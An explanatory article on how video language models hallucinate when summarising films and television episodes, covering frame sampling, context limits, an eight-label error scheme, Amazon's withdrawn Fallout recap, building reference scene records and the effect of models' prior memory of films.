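# Invented events and confused characters in AI summaries of films and television episodes

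## How a model summarises a film and where mistakes enter

A video language model takes frames from a video, and often its sound or subtitles, as input and answers in text. It can summarise the plot of a film or television episode. Mahon and Lapata (2025), in *ScreenWriter*, give the volume of new releases as the reason to automate this work, since viewers want to browse films or recall a story without watching it again. The summaries tend to read smoothly, which makes their mistakes hard to spot. A model may credit one character with another's actions, or describe a scene that is not in the film.

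A hallucination is a statement in a summary that the film contradicts or does not support. *Distorted or Fabricated?*, a survey of the field by Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), uses a narrower definition that covers only contradictions. An omission is an event that matters to the story but is missing from the summary. A claim is the smallest statement in a summary that a checker can judge true or false by itself. "Anna burns her sister's letter" contains two claims, that Anna burned a letter and that the letter was her sister's. Precision is the share of a summary's claims that are true, so a summary with 17 true claims out of 20 has a precision of 85%. Recall is the share of the facts in a reference account of the film that the summary includes, so a summary that includes 10 of 40 facts has a recall of 25%.

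### What the model receives

A 112-minute feature film has about 161,000 frames at the usual 24 frames a second. Almost no system passes all of them to a model. Software first selects a limited number of frames, a step called frame sampling, and an image encoder turns each one into tokens, the units a language model processes. The prompt also becomes tokens, as do the subtitles or automatic transcript if the user supplies one. Some models also take the soundtrack directly.

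The gap between frames is the running time divided by the number of frames. In *Do Video-LLMs Actually Watch?*, Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models 16 evenly spaced frames per episode, a common number in research. That is one frame about every 73 seconds for a 19.4-minute episode of *The Big Bang Theory*, every 92 seconds for a 24.6-minute episode of *Friends*, and every 155 seconds for a 41.3-minute episode of *Castle*. In a 112-minute film, 16 frames would be seven minutes apart. Other systems fix the rate instead of the total, so the same film yields 1,344 frames at 0.2 frames per second, or 6,720 at one per second.

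Suppose forty minutes into this film, Anna takes a letter from her sister Ruth's coat and burns it in the kitchen stove. The burning is a single six-second shot with no dialogue. An hour later their friend Tom, who wants to protect Anna, tells Ruth that he burned it. When a shot is shorter than the gap between sampled frames, the chance that a frame falls inside it is roughly the length of the shot divided by the gap. With 16 frames for the whole film, the gap is 420 seconds, so the chance is about 1.4%. With one frame every five seconds, at least one is certain to fall inside the shot.

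Al-Ratrout's group found some direct evidence that the gap matters. They asked the models in what order a named character changed outfits, first with evenly spaced frames and then with one frame from each stretch of the episode that the correct answer depended on. On *Castle*, the hand-picked frames raised the accuracy of InternVL2-8B from 29.6% to 50.0% and that of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 28.6% to 47.9%. On the much shorter *Big Bang Theory* episodes, they did not improve accuracy. A low score on a long episode can therefore be partly due to how the frames were sampled, though doubling the number of frames did not make the models better at following a named person.

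### How much fits in late 2026

The leading models now take far more than 16 frames, but they differ in what they accept. Gemini models take video files directly. Google's developer documentation says they sample one frame per second by default and use 66 tokens per frame at low resolution or 258 at high, plus 32 tokens per second of audio. Models with a context window of a million tokens (the most text, image and sound they can take in at once) accept up to three hours of video at low resolution or one hour at high. AI Toolbox (2026), a third-party guide, lists a context window of 1,048,576 tokens for Gemini 4 Carbon.

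The 112-minute film needs about 660,000 tokens at low resolution and 1.95 million at high, so only the low setting fits. Halving the frame rate is not quite enough to make the high setting fit, because 3,360 frames and the soundtrack still need about 1.08 million tokens. At one frame every five seconds, the film fits at high resolution, using around 560,000 tokens. Someone preparing a summary therefore has to choose between more frames and sharper ones. Google notes that higher resolution helps a model read fine text and identify small details, which in a drama might include the name on an envelope. It also warns that one frame per second may miss details when scenes change quickly.

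According to Google Cloud's *Video understanding* page, some models accept at most about 45 minutes of video with sound or an hour without, which is enough for a television episode but not for a feature film.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens and accepts text and images as inputs, but not audio or video. The user therefore has to extract stills and supply a transcript. OpenAI allows up to 1,500 images per request, or one every 4.5 seconds of the film. At the "low" detail setting, a widescreen still shrinks to 512 by 288 pixels and takes 173 tokens, so 1,500 of them take about 260,000. At the "high" setting, a full-HD still takes 2,448 tokens, so 428 of them would fill the window and leave no room for the transcript.

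Claude models also work from stills. Anthropic's *Vision* guide describes image input for models up to Claude Fable 5.2. The website VibeReference, a weaker source, gives a limit of 600 images per request through the programming interface, or 100 for models with a 200,000-token window. Open models that people can run themselves may accept much less. NVIDIA (2026) lists a limit of 60 seconds of video, at one frame per second, for Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model.

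What these limits mean for the burning letter is easy to work out:

| Frames taken from the 112-minute film | Gap between frames | Chance of a frame inside a six-second shot |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 minutes | 1.4% |
| 428 (full-HD stills, million-token window) | 15.7 seconds | 38% |
| 600 | 11.2 seconds | 54% |
| 1,344 (0.2 per second) | 5 seconds | certain |
| 1,500 | 4.5 seconds | certain |
| 6,720 (one per second) | 1 second | certain, about six frames |

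### Feeding the whole film to one model

The simpler of the two main designs puts everything into a single request. Software samples frames from the film, adds the soundtrack or transcript, and appends the instruction. The model then writes the whole summary at once. This design has a major advantage: the input contains both the kitchen scene and Tom's confession, so the model has the information it needs to work out that Tom is lying.

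Mistakes about the letter can still enter at several points. If the model received no frame from the shot, Tom's line is its only information about the burning, and it will probably report that Tom burned the letter, which would fit the rest of the plot.

If one frame did fall inside the shot, it shows a woman at a lit stove with paper in her hand. She could be burning a letter, lighting the fire or reading a recipe. An action is a change over time, so a model often has to guess it from a single still. Huang and colleagues describe models that predict a typical event from the setting alone, and in a kitchen the typical event is cooking.

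The model also has to identify the woman. It gets the name "Anna" from the dialogue and her face from the picture, and it must connect the two, perhaps using a breakfast scene half an hour earlier in which Ruth says "Anna, sit down" to one of three people at the table. If it connects the name to the wrong face there, it may attribute every later action of Anna's to someone else. It can then read the shot correctly ("a woman burns a letter") but make a false claim in the summary ("Ruth burns a letter").

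Finally, the model has to compress nearly two hours into a few hundred words. It may combine details from separate scenes and write that Anna burns the letter in front of Tom, who was never in the kitchen. With no intermediate steps to check, the user cannot tell from the summary whether an error came from a missing frame, a misidentified face or two merged scenes.

*Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) describes a variant Google recently added, in which the model searches the film instead of taking it in at a fixed rate. The model selects which stretches to load, at what speed, and whether as frames, sound or transcript. Doshi and Lučić report up to 88% fewer tokens and up to 7% better accuracy on standard video-analysis benchmarks. It is less clear whether these gains carry over to plot summaries, because a request to summarise a film doesn't specify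 what to look for, as a question such as "who burns the letter?" does. If the model reads the transcript first and loads frames only where the dialogue points to something, it would skip a silent shot.

### Describing scenes and merging the descriptions

The other design cuts the film into scenes, turns each scene into text, and summarises the text. It arose partly because whole films did not fit into earlier models, and it is still useful where the input limit is tight. Mahon and Lapata's ScreenWriter is a well-documented example. It takes as input the film itself and a set of actors' photographs labelled with their characters' names.

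Summarising a film begins with speech recognition, which produces a transcript with numbered speakers, such as "Speaker 7" and "Speaker 12". Mahon and Lapata point out that this transcript has no character names or scene breaks, and that it leaves out anything that happens without words, such as a fight or a kiss.

Next, the system finds the scenes. It extracts around 1,000 keyframes from a feature film, represents each as a list of numbers, and uses an exact search to find the division into scenes that would take the fewest bits to store. Each extra scene adds bits because the system must store an average image for it. But frames that resemble their scene's average take fewer bits to store, so grouping similar frames saves bits. Because the method relies on what the images look like, it may split a single dramatic scene that moves from a dark hallway to a bright kitchen, so that Anna takes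 the letter in one scene and burns it in another.

ScreenWriter then matches character names to the numbered speakers. For each character and each scene, it scores how closely any face in the scene matches photographs of the actor, with lower scores for closer matches. It averages these scores over all the scenes in which a numbered speaker talks, then picks the overall pairing of names and speakers with the lowest total. A speaker who matches no character better than chance keeps their number. A wrong pairing mislabels that speaker's lines throughout the film.

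To add visual information, the system takes three evenly spaced keyframes from each scene and has an image model caption them. *MovieTeller* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a single keyframe per scene and merges the descriptions into chapters first. If the kitchen scene lasts two minutes and the three stills are about 40 seconds apart, the six-second shot has about a 15% chance of appearing in any of them. If it does, the caption might read "a woman standing at a stove with a piece of paper". ScreenWriter replaces words like "woman" with a character's name where it can infer one, but with two sisters in the house it could infer the wrong name.

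In the last stage, a language model condenses each scene and combines the results into a synopsis, and it can lose a correct observation along the way. Read by itself, the kitchen scene is mostly two people arguing about money, and the piece of paper looks like a minor detail. Its importance only becomes clear an hour later, in a scene the model isn't given when it condenses this one. If the detail survives as "a woman burns some paper", the model then has to reconcile it with a much more explicit line in which Tom says "I burned it". It has only text at this point, so it can't check the frames to see who burned the paper.

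In return, the scene-by-scene design lets a checker trace mistakes. The transcript, captions and scene summaries are all readable, so a checker who finds "Tom burns the letter" in the synopsis can go back and see which stage left Anna out.

### Why drama is harder than a short clip

Much of what researchers know about hallucination in video comes from short clips. Of the 19 benchmarks that Huang and colleagues tabulate, only four include videos longer than five minutes. In a 20-second clip, "the man in the blue shirt" is enough to identify a person. In a film, the same man may return in a suit, then in a hospital gown, then ten years older with a beard, and a model must recognise him each time to follow the story. Clothing is the easiest cue to pick up from a small, low-resolution still, but it is the least reliable one for tracking a character through a two-hour film.

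Films cut back and forth between storylines, so two neighbouring frames in the sample may show different people in different cities, with nothing in the frames to mark them as belonging to separate plots. Flashbacks show earlier events later in the film. Viewers recognise them from a caption, a change of colour or a younger actor, but a model given one frame every five seconds can easily miss a caption that stays up for three. It may then wrongly place a childhood quarrel after a funeral.

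Speech also often comes from someone off screen, such as a voice on the telephone, a narrator, or a person who answers while the camera stays on the listener. A model that assigns each line to the face on screen will misattribute these lines. ScreenWriter relies on the weaker assumption that whoever speaks in a scene appears at some point in it. This works for the listener shot but not for the telephone call. Sound can also cause a model to misread the image. Huang and colleagues describe models that report an action because of a noise, or infer an emotion from the tone of a voice when the face shows something else.

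A model can also make a mistake by repeating a character's lie as fact. In this film, "Tom says that he burned the letter" is true and "Tom burned the letter" is false, but both are based on the same line of dialogue. To tell them apart, a model needs the six seconds of footage in the kitchen, the right name for the woman at the stove, and some reason to trust a silent image over a plain confession. The transcript supports Tom's version because it includes his lie but not what Anna did.

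## Labelling the errors in a summary

A list of true and false claims lets a checker count a summary's errors but doesn't show what kind they are. The kind matters because different errors need different fixes. A model that keeps confusing two sisters may need labelled photographs of the actors, while one that keeps missing silent scenes may need more frames.

Eight labels cover most plot errors. To apply them, the checker compares the summary with a reference record, an account of what happens in the film. The examples below again use the film in which Anna burns her sister Ruth's letter and Tom takes the blame.

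| Label | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong person | Would changing one name make the claim true? | "Ruth burns the letter." |
| Reversed roles | Would swapping two names make the claim true? | "Ruth takes a letter from Anna's coat." |
| Invented event | Does the film contain no event that the claim could be a garbled version of? | "Anna throws Tom out of the house." |
| Mixed event | Does the claim present two separate events as one? | "Anna burns the letter during breakfast with Ruth." |
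| Wrong order or cause | Did both events happen, but in another order or without the causal link in the claim? | "After Tom's confession, Anna burns the letter." |
| Wrong setting or time | Would changing only the place, date or period make the claim true? | "Anna burns the letter in a hotel room." |
| Unsupported motive | Does the claim give a reason, intention or feeling that nothing in the film shows or states? | "Anna burns the letter out of jealousy." |
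| Omission | Does the reference record contain an event that matters to the story and that no claim covers? | The summary never mentions that Anna burned the letter. |

Character confusion means naming the wrong person for an action, line, trait or relationship. "Wrong person" and "reversed roles" are both forms of it, but reversed roles are worth labelling separately because they are easy to miss. A checker who only asks whether Anna, Ruth, a coat and a letter belong in the scene will pass "Ruth takes a letter from Anna's coat" even if Anna took the letter from Ruth's coat.

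A checker should label a false claim by finding the smallest correction that would make it true, and should try invented event last. If Anna burns a letter and the summary says "Ruth burns the letter", changing one name corrects the claim, so the label is wrong person. The claim does describe something that never happens, but so does almost every error, so that isn't enough to make it an invented event. A separate rule is needed when a claim could be labelled either mixed event or wrong setting or time, as with "Anna burns the letter during breakfast with Ruth". This is a mixed event because the checker can point to the breakfast in a real scene half an hour earlier. If there were no such scene, the label would be wrong setting or time.

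Next to the label, the checker should note whether the film contradicts the claim or merely fails to support it, because this distinction can change an error rate a great deal. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) used a language model to judge each sentence in 41,331 AI summaries of news articles as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. On average, the article fully supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The error rate would be 2.5% if only contradictions counted, but about 17% if unsupported statements counted too. Rates for news text don't carry over to film, but anyone who publishes an error rate for film summaries must also choose which of these to count.

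### How the labels relate to published schemes

The April 2026 survey by Huang and colleagues sorts hallucinations by whether the video contains visual evidence for the thing the model got wrong. An error is a dynamic distortion if the evidence is there but the model misjudged how the pieces fit together, and a content fabrication if there is no such evidence. In their example, a model outputs "The person is standing up". This is a dynamic distortion if the person visibly sits down and the model reversed the movement, and a content fabrication if the person neither sits down nor stands up.

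Their decision checklist then splits each type in two. A dynamic distortion is either an error of order, duration or count, or a confusion of people or scenes. A content fabrication occurs either when the model fills in what usually happens, such as a watermelon breaking after a gunshot when it actually stayed whole, or when the model relies on the sound even though the picture contradicts it.

The checklist is hard to apply because the right label partly depends on why the model made the error. For example, a summary might say "Tom burned the letter" when the film shows someone else burning it. This suggests a confusion of people. But if the model relied on Tom's line instead of the picture, the same error counts as sound overriding the picture, which is a content fabrication. A checker who has only the summary and the film can't tell which happened. Under the eight labels, it is a wrong-person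 error in both cases.

*Exploring Hallucination of Large Multimodal Models in Video Understanding* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2025) presents HAVEN, a benchmark that groups errors by what they are about. Object errors concern whether a thing is present, what it looks like and what emotion a character displays. Scene errors concern the location, season, time of day and general setting. Event errors concern actions, their order and how characters interact. The benchmark has 6,497 questions about video clips, most of which are under 20 seconds long and none over 70 seconds.

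HAVEN's categories are simple to apply, but its event category is too broad for a plot summary. It would include "Ruth burns the letter", "Anna throws Tom out of the house" and "After Tom's confession, Anna burns the letter", which are quite different mistakes. Separating scenes from events still seems worthwhile, because all 16 models that Gao's group tested were more accurate about scenes than about events on questions designed to conflict with what the models had learned to expect. Most were open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and the only commercial one was GPT-4o-mini, so the gap may be different in 2026 models.

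| Label | Huang and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong person | Dynamic distortion (people) | Event |
| Reversed roles | Dynamic distortion, with no exact subtype | Event |
| Invented event | Content fabrication | Event |
| Mixed event | Dynamic distortion (scenes) | Event |
| Wrong order or cause | Dynamic distortion (order) | Event |
| Wrong setting or time | No exact match | Scene |
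| Unsupported motive | Content fabrication is the nearest match | Object, if it is a displayed emotion |
| Omission | None | None |

Neither scheme has a category for omissions, although some of the benchmarks in the survey measure them. The survey also includes wrong durations and counts, which have no label of their own among the eight. A wrong duration fits under "wrong setting or time". If Tom visits the house twice and the summary says he visits three times, the extra visit is an invented event.

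### Rules for hard cases

Films skip much of what happens and rely on viewers to fill it in. If Anna opens the stove with the letter in her hand and the next shot shows ash, a summary can say that she burned it. A checker should accept an inference when the film leaves no other reasonable explanation. A long look across a table isn't enough to support "Ruth suspects Anna", because the look could have other explanations.

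People also make such inferences without noticing. *Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026) borrows from an experiment in which psychologists removed the moment of contact, such as a kick, from a video. When the remaining footage implied the contact, people often reported having seen it. The benchmark counts the same answer from a model as a hallucination, which makes sense for a question about what a clip shows. A plot summary describes what happens in the story, so it can say "Anna burned the letter" even if the film only implies it. "We see the letter in flames" would be an error because the film doesn't show the fire.

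Paraphrase is harder to judge because every summary has to reword and compress. In the news study, a closer reading of 880 sentences found that inaccuracies mostly came from loose rewording or added information, and rarely from wholly fabricated content. A paraphrase should pass if it keeps the people, the action and the outcome, and adds nothing that a reader would take as a new fact. For example, "Anna destroys the letter" passes, but "Anna destroys the evidence" fails unless the film establishes what the letter would prove.

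When a character lies, the verb in the summary often determines whether the summary is wrong. "Tells" would be correct, but "Tom reveals that he burned the letter" and "Tom admits burning the letter" both present the lie as fact, so they are wrong-person errors. A summary that reports Tom's statement correctly but never mentions what Anna did contains no false claim, but the omission is serious because the reader will probably believe Tom.

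Suppose the film ends with Ruth outside Anna's door, her hand raised to knock. The reference record should describe the shot and list the readings it allows. "Ruth goes to Anna's door" and "the film leaves open whether Ruth forgives her" are both true. "Ruth forgives Anna" states one possible reading as fact. Nothing in the film contradicts it, so the checker marks it as unsupported rather than contradicted, and labels it an invented event.

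The checker has to split a sentence with several errors into separate claims before labelling them. "Ruth burns the letter in a hotel room out of jealousy" makes claims about who burned the letter, where, and why. The checker judges each claim as if the other two were right, which gives a wrong person, a wrong setting and an unsupported motive. Otherwise the error about Ruth would make the other two claims wrong as well, since she didn't burn the letter anywhere or for any reason. If the summary later repeats that Ruth burned the letter, the checker gives the repeat the same label and notes that it is a repeat, so that whoever scores the summary can count the error once.

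### Amazon's recap of *Fallout*

In November 2025, Amazon announced Video Recaps, a Prime Video feature that it said used AI to pick out a show's most important plot points and combine them with narration, snippets of dialogue and music. One recap covered the first season of *Fallout*, a series about the aftermath of a nuclear war. TheWrap's *Amazon Puts Error-Riddled AI 'Fallout' Recap Back in the Vault* reported that Prime Video took the recap down in December, days before the second season began, after viewers pointed out mistakes.

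One mistake was the date of the flashbacks to life before the bombs fell. The narrator set them in the 1950s, which the series plainly contradicts by setting them in 2077. Changing the date makes the claim true, so the label is "wrong setting or time".

The other was about the finale, in which a bounty hunter known as the Ghoul lets the heroine, Lucy, choose between staying behind and going with him to find her father in New Vegas. In the recap, her choice was to die or join him. Reports differ on the recap's exact wording. Newswav's *Amazon removes AI recap from Fallout after mistakes* quotes a viewer's post that gives it as "die, or join him", while Gizmodo has "die here or leave with me". The viewer added that the line sounded as if the Ghoul would be the one to kill her.

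This sentence contains two claims. One, that the Ghoul invites Lucy to join him, is true. The other, that her alternative is death, is an invented event because he never makes that threat. A reader would take the threat as a new fact, and it turns an offer into coercion. A lenient checker could still pass it as a dramatic paraphrase, arguing that staying behind in a wasteland might well be fatal.

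The causes of both errors are uncertain. TheWrap attributes the wrong date to the show's retro-futuristic design, which makes the flashbacks look like the 1950s, and The A.V. Club's *Amazon nukes AI-generated Fallout recaps* quotes a similar explanation from the website GamesRadar. This is plausible, but the date could also have come from text the model had processed about the show's style, or from a person editing the script. Amazon has said that X-Ray Recaps, the older text feature on which Video Recaps builds, analyses video segments together with subtitles or dialogue. That doesn't establish what the system received for *Fallout*, or whether anyone checked the narration.

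Even the reason for the withdrawal is an inference, though a strong one. Engadget's *Amazon pulls its bad AI video recaps after Fallout fallout* reported that the recaps for all five shows in the test had disappeared from the web version of Prime Video, and that Amazon had not yet answered Engadget's question about why. In a checker's notes, "misled by the set design" belongs in a column for possible causes, separate from errors such as "1950s, should be 2077".

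### How serious an error is

Two errors with the same label can differ in importance, so the checker should record severity separately. An error is critical if a reader who trusted the summary would misunderstand a main character's decision, the outcome of the story or the reason for a later event. Moving the burning of the letter from the kitchen to a hotel room changes little, but saying that Ruth burned it means Tom's lie no longer makes sense. Both *Fallout* errors are critical. One places the last days before a nuclear war more than a century too early, and the other changes why Lucy leaves with the Ghoul, which viewers need to understand before they start the second season.

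Omissions can be critical even when every sentence in the summary is true. Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, had AI models summarise videos of a car hitting a pedestrian. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), they gave each of two 25-second animated clips five times to ChatGPT-5.5 and five times to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, asking for a factual summary of at least 300 words. Of the 20 summaries, 19 failed to mention the collision. All 20 contained mistakes, and 60% added things that were not in the clip, such as extra pedestrians or vehicles.

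According to Ruslan Khusainov's Russian-language report on the study, *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях* (2026), the researchers listed 19 central details in advance. On average, the summaries left out 51.6% of them. A summary that included every detail except the collision would have 95% recall and could have 100% precision, but it would be useless as an account of the accident. A checker therefore has to decide which events are critical before reading the summary.

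Each of these clips shows a single incident, with no plot to follow over two hours, and the study covers only two clips, one prompt and two models older than the GPT-6 and Gemini 4 families. The figure of 19 out of 20 is therefore no basis for estimating how often a current model would leave out the climax of a film.

The other half of the study is more relevant to the checker's work. Participants watched one of the clips and, one or two days later, read a summary that described the road sign at the junction either correctly or incorrectly, then answered questions about the clip. According to SmarterArticles, 83.6% of those who read a correct summary remembered whether the sign was a stop sign or a yield sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one. The researchers inserted the wrong sign themselves, so the experiment measured the effect of one planted error, not of the models'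 own mistakes.

Believing that an AI wrote the summary did not make people significantly more accurate. Khusainov reports that, among participants who read the wrong sign, 46.3% of those who believed the text came from an AI answered correctly, compared with 43.4% of those who believed a professional transcriber had written it. A checker who compares a summary with their memory of a film they watched yesterday could make the same mistake. Checking each claim against the scene is safer, even when the summary matches what the checker remembers.

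## Establishing what happens in the film

A summary of a few hundred words can easily contain fifty claims, and checking each one requires finding the relevant scene. A reference record of the film's events saves the checker from searching the film for every claim. Making a record from scratch is slow. Using an existing text, such as the screenplay or a published plot summary, is quicker, but all of these texts leave things out, and some describe things that aren't in the finished film.

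### What the possible sources contain

One of the less familiar sources is audio description, in which a narrator uses the gaps between lines of dialogue to describe the picture for blind viewers.

| Source | Contains | Lacks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching and annotating | Whatever the watcher notices in picture and sound | Events the watcher misses | Perhaps ten hours for a feature film |
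| Screenplay | Dialogue with speaker names, actions, intentions | Changes during shooting and editing | Often free, but several hours to turn into clean text |
| Subtitles | Dialogue with times | Most speaker names, silent action | Low, since they usually come with the film |
| Speaker-labelled transcript | Dialogue with times and speakers | Silent action, and some labels are wrong | Low for the software, higher for the corrections |
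| Audio description | Important actions, places and people on screen | The dialogue, and anything that didn't fit between the lines | Transcription of an existing track, or up to 60 hours' work for a new one |
| Published plot summary | Main events and the ending | Most scenes, times and visual details | Usually free |
| Recap video | Selected footage with narration | Scenes the editor left out | Usually free, but needs transcribing and checking |

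A screenplay names every speaker and describes the action, but it can differ from the finished film because writers complete it before the shoot. *REFRAMED* (Sterner, Lapata and colleagues, 2026) counts 113 scenes in the 2012 film of *Les Misérables*, against 133 in its screenplay. *Movienet* (2019) reports that many scripted scenes never reached the final cut of the episodes it covers.

Scenes that stay in the film can also differ from the script. *Movie Description* (Rohrbach, Torabi and colleagues, 2016) compares scripts with audio descriptions of the same films. In the script of *This Is 40*, Debbie brushes her teeth after a secret cigarette, but in the audio description she pops gum into her mouth. A checker who relied on the script would mark a correct claim about the gum as an error.

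The opposite mistake is also possible, because scripts describe what characters think. In the audio description of *The Ugly Truth*, Abby kisses Mike passionately. The script adds that "for the first time in her life, she stops thinking". If a summary repeated this, the script would seem to support it, even though a viewer might have no way of knowing Abby's motive. Some benchmarks, such as LF-VideoQA, nevertheless start from screenplays.

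Subtitles follow the finished film, but they rarely name the speaker. Subtitles for deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers add important sounds and identify speakers where it is unclear who is talking. They also simplify fast speech. *Comparing British and American Audio Description of Movies* (Sterner, Lascarides and Keller, 2026) gives an example in which "maybe this was gonna be more effective" becomes "this would be more effective", which removes the character's doubt.

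Software can add speaker names, but not reliably enough for checking who said what. In *What, When, and How* (Sterner, Lapata and colleagues, 2026), automatic speaker labelling reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 77.9 out of 100, and automatic face naming reached 73.7. A wrong label in the record can make a correct claim look like character confusion, so a person has to confirm the names. Giving the transcription software a list of character names helps with spelling. In tests on audio-description soundtracks for REFRAMED, WhisperX, a widely used open system, got 22.3% of names wrong without such a list and 7.2% with one.

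Audio description is the best existing written source for silent action, because the describer works from the finished film. It also contains more character names than subtitles do. Across 206 films, the average was 449 in American descriptions, 341 in British ones and 217 in subtitles.

Describers still have to choose what to mention, and one professional may leave out a fact that two others include. For one film, the REFRAMED researchers had three professional descriptions and wrote questions about facts that two of them contained. Given the third description, a language model could answer 69.6% of these questions. With no description, it answered 41.4% across the full set of ten films.

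Timing causes two smaller problems. Describers may mention an action up to about ten seconds before or after it happens, so the timestamp can point to the wrong shot. They may also name a character early. One British description of *Oppenheimer* names the board member Ward Evans eight minutes before anyone says his name. The description helps establish who he is, but not when the audience finds out.

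Plot summaries tend to favour what characters say. In *Short Film Dataset (SFD)*, Ghermi, Wang and colleagues (2024) based their questions on synopses averaging 97 words, and found that language models given only the films' transcripts could match people at answering them. Evidently, most of what those synopses contained could be learned from dialogue. A synopsis of the film about the burned letter might mention Tom's confession but skip the silent shot of Anna at the stove, so the true claim "Anna burns the letter" would look unsupported. Recap videos, which the benchmark MovieRecapsQA uses as a source of facts, are also selective, and their narration can be wrong, as in the *Fallout* recap.

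These texts are useful for finding a scene or drafting a record. But if a claim is missing from them or contradicts them, the checker should watch the scene before marking it as an error.

### Making a scene record

1. **Watch the whole film first.** In *Movie101v2* (Yue, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), annotators looked at 1,000 film clips and judged that 41.8% could not be narrated accurately without knowing the earlier plot.
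2. **List the characters.** Give each one a picture, a main name and any other names. Yue's group found cast lists with characters missing, and narrations that called the same person by different names.
3. **Split the film into scenes.** Start a new scene when the place or time changes, not whenever the camera angle does. An older dataset, whose annotators saw only stills from neighbouring shots, divided *Les Misérables* into 228 scenes, twice as many as the REFRAMED annotator. Continuous action through adjoining rooms can stay in one scene.
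4. **Describe each scene.** Record the time, place, people present, actions, and facts that are only seen. Keep what characters say about events separate from the events themselves.
5. **Ask a second person to check it.** Bamman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films*, had researchers answer questions that their colleagues had written about ten films. They could go back to the film as often as they liked, but they still agreed with the expected answer only 82.0% of the time. Some questions were ambiguous, and others depended on a scene that was easy to miss.

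In the ten full films that Sterner's group annotated, scenes last 57.4 seconds on average. At that rate, a 112-minute film has about 117 scenes. If each scene takes five minutes to record, the whole film takes nearly ten hours.

The scene in which Anna burns the letter could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scene and time | Scene 41, 00:39:40 to 00:41:40 |
| Place | Hallway and kitchen of the sisters' house |
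| Time in the story | Evening of the same day as the breakfast in scene 11 |
| People seen | Anna; Mr Hale, the landlord, until 00:41:05 |
| People only heard | Ruth, singing upstairs |
| Actions | Anna takes a letter from Ruth's coat. She and Mr Hale argue about money. He leaves. She burns the letter in the stove. |
| Statements by characters | Mr Hale says the rent is two months late. |
| Facts only seen | Anna takes the letter. Anna is the person who burns it (00:41:20 to 00:41:26). |
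| Left open | Whether Anna has read the letter |
| Critical event | Anna burns the letter. |

Under "facts only seen", the checker should list what someone could not learn by reading the dialogue of the whole film. That reader would learn from Tom's confession that the letter burned, but not that Anna burned it, so only Anna's role belongs in this row. In the record for the later scene, "Tom says he burned the letter" goes under statements, so that his lie isn't recorded as a fact.

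Software can produce a first draft of the record of what happens in a film. *Unified Agentic Video Editing Across Levels of Complexity and Creativity* (Nath, Ferres and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the media company Bertelsmann that summarizes each scene, lists its dialogue, characters and timestamps, and describes individual shots. The draft saves typing, but a person has to check it against the film. Otherwise, the record may contain the same mistakes as the summary being checked.

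### When the model already knows the story

A model can summarise a famous film without using the video, because its training data may include plot summaries, reviews and discussions of the film. A test on such a film partly measures memory, so it can overstate how well the model would summarise an unfamiliar one.

A model's memory of other versions of a story can also introduce errors. *Analyzing Film Adaptation through Narrative Alignment* (2023) notes that the screenplay of the second *Harry Potter* film gives Harry lines about missing a train that belong to Ron in the novel. If the finished film follows the script, a model that remembers the novel could name the wrong speaker. Remakes carry a similar risk. The heroine of *A Star Is Born* is an actress in the 1937 film and a singer in the 2018 version, so if a summary of the older film includes a concert tour, that detail probably came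 from the newer one.

Nath's group came across the effect of memory while testing automatically edited video summaries of a popular television series. They wrote 22 four-option questions for each of four episodes and 21 for a fifth. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 96% correctly when given the summaries, each less than two minutes long. It answered 69% correctly with no video, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

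The researchers attribute the high baseline to prior knowledge of the series. They are probably right, but the result doesn't isolate memory from other causes. Nine of the 22 questions for a full episode used photographs of characters, so the model had some pictures even without the video, and implausible wrong answers may have helped it guess. A similar quiz on an unreleased series would have been a useful comparison, but confidentiality ruled it out. The summaries added 27 percentage points to the baseline, so the 96% score overstates how much they helped.

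Newer models also remember much older films. Bamman's group wrote 779 four-option questions about 61 popular Hollywood films released between 1929 and 1963. Given only a film's title and year, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 39.4% correctly, Claude Opus 4.7 40.7% and GPT-5.5 38.8%. The researchers then removed the questions that these models most often got right, until average accuracy fell to about 25%, which is chance. This removed 39% of the questions about how a film represents gender and social groups, 21% of those about plot, and only 13% of those about setting. Small details of a room are therefore better evidence that a model used the video than themes or major plot points, which people discuss online.

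A model's memory of a film may affect even the intermediate descriptions in a scene-by-scene system. When Claude Haiku 4.5 answered questions using Gemini 3 Flash's descriptions of clips, it tended to do better on films where Gemini also did better without any video (a correlation of 0.37). Bamman's group concludes that Gemini's knowledge of the films influenced its descriptions, but the questions about some films may have been easier to guess.

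### Reducing the effect of memory

The safest test film is one released after the model's training data ends, or not yet released. The tester also has to turn off web search. Even then, the training data may cover the novel, the trailer or an earlier season. Testing with an unreleased film requires the owner's permission, which makes the test hard for others to repeat. A recent film stops being safe when newer models train on text about it.

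Obscure films are easier to obtain. Ghermi's group asked 2024-era models, given only the films' titles, about the films' stories. The best scores were 71.3% and 76.0% on two benchmarks of well-known films, but 36.0% on 1,078 amateur shorts. But the shorts average 13 minutes, so they don't test whether a model can follow a two-hour plot. They are also on YouTube, so they may be in later models' training data.

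Openly licensed films can still be well known. The films in Bamman's test are probably in the public domain, but they were also box-office hits. On MF2, a benchmark that includes older films, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66.3% when given only the title and release date, compared with 50% for guessing.

Another option is to change the characters' names in the transcript and cast list. If Anna becomes Clara everywhere in the input but the summary still calls her Anna, the name must have come from the model's memory. *LastingBench* (2025) uses a related test, changing a written question so that the original answer is no longer correct and checking whether the model still gives that answer.

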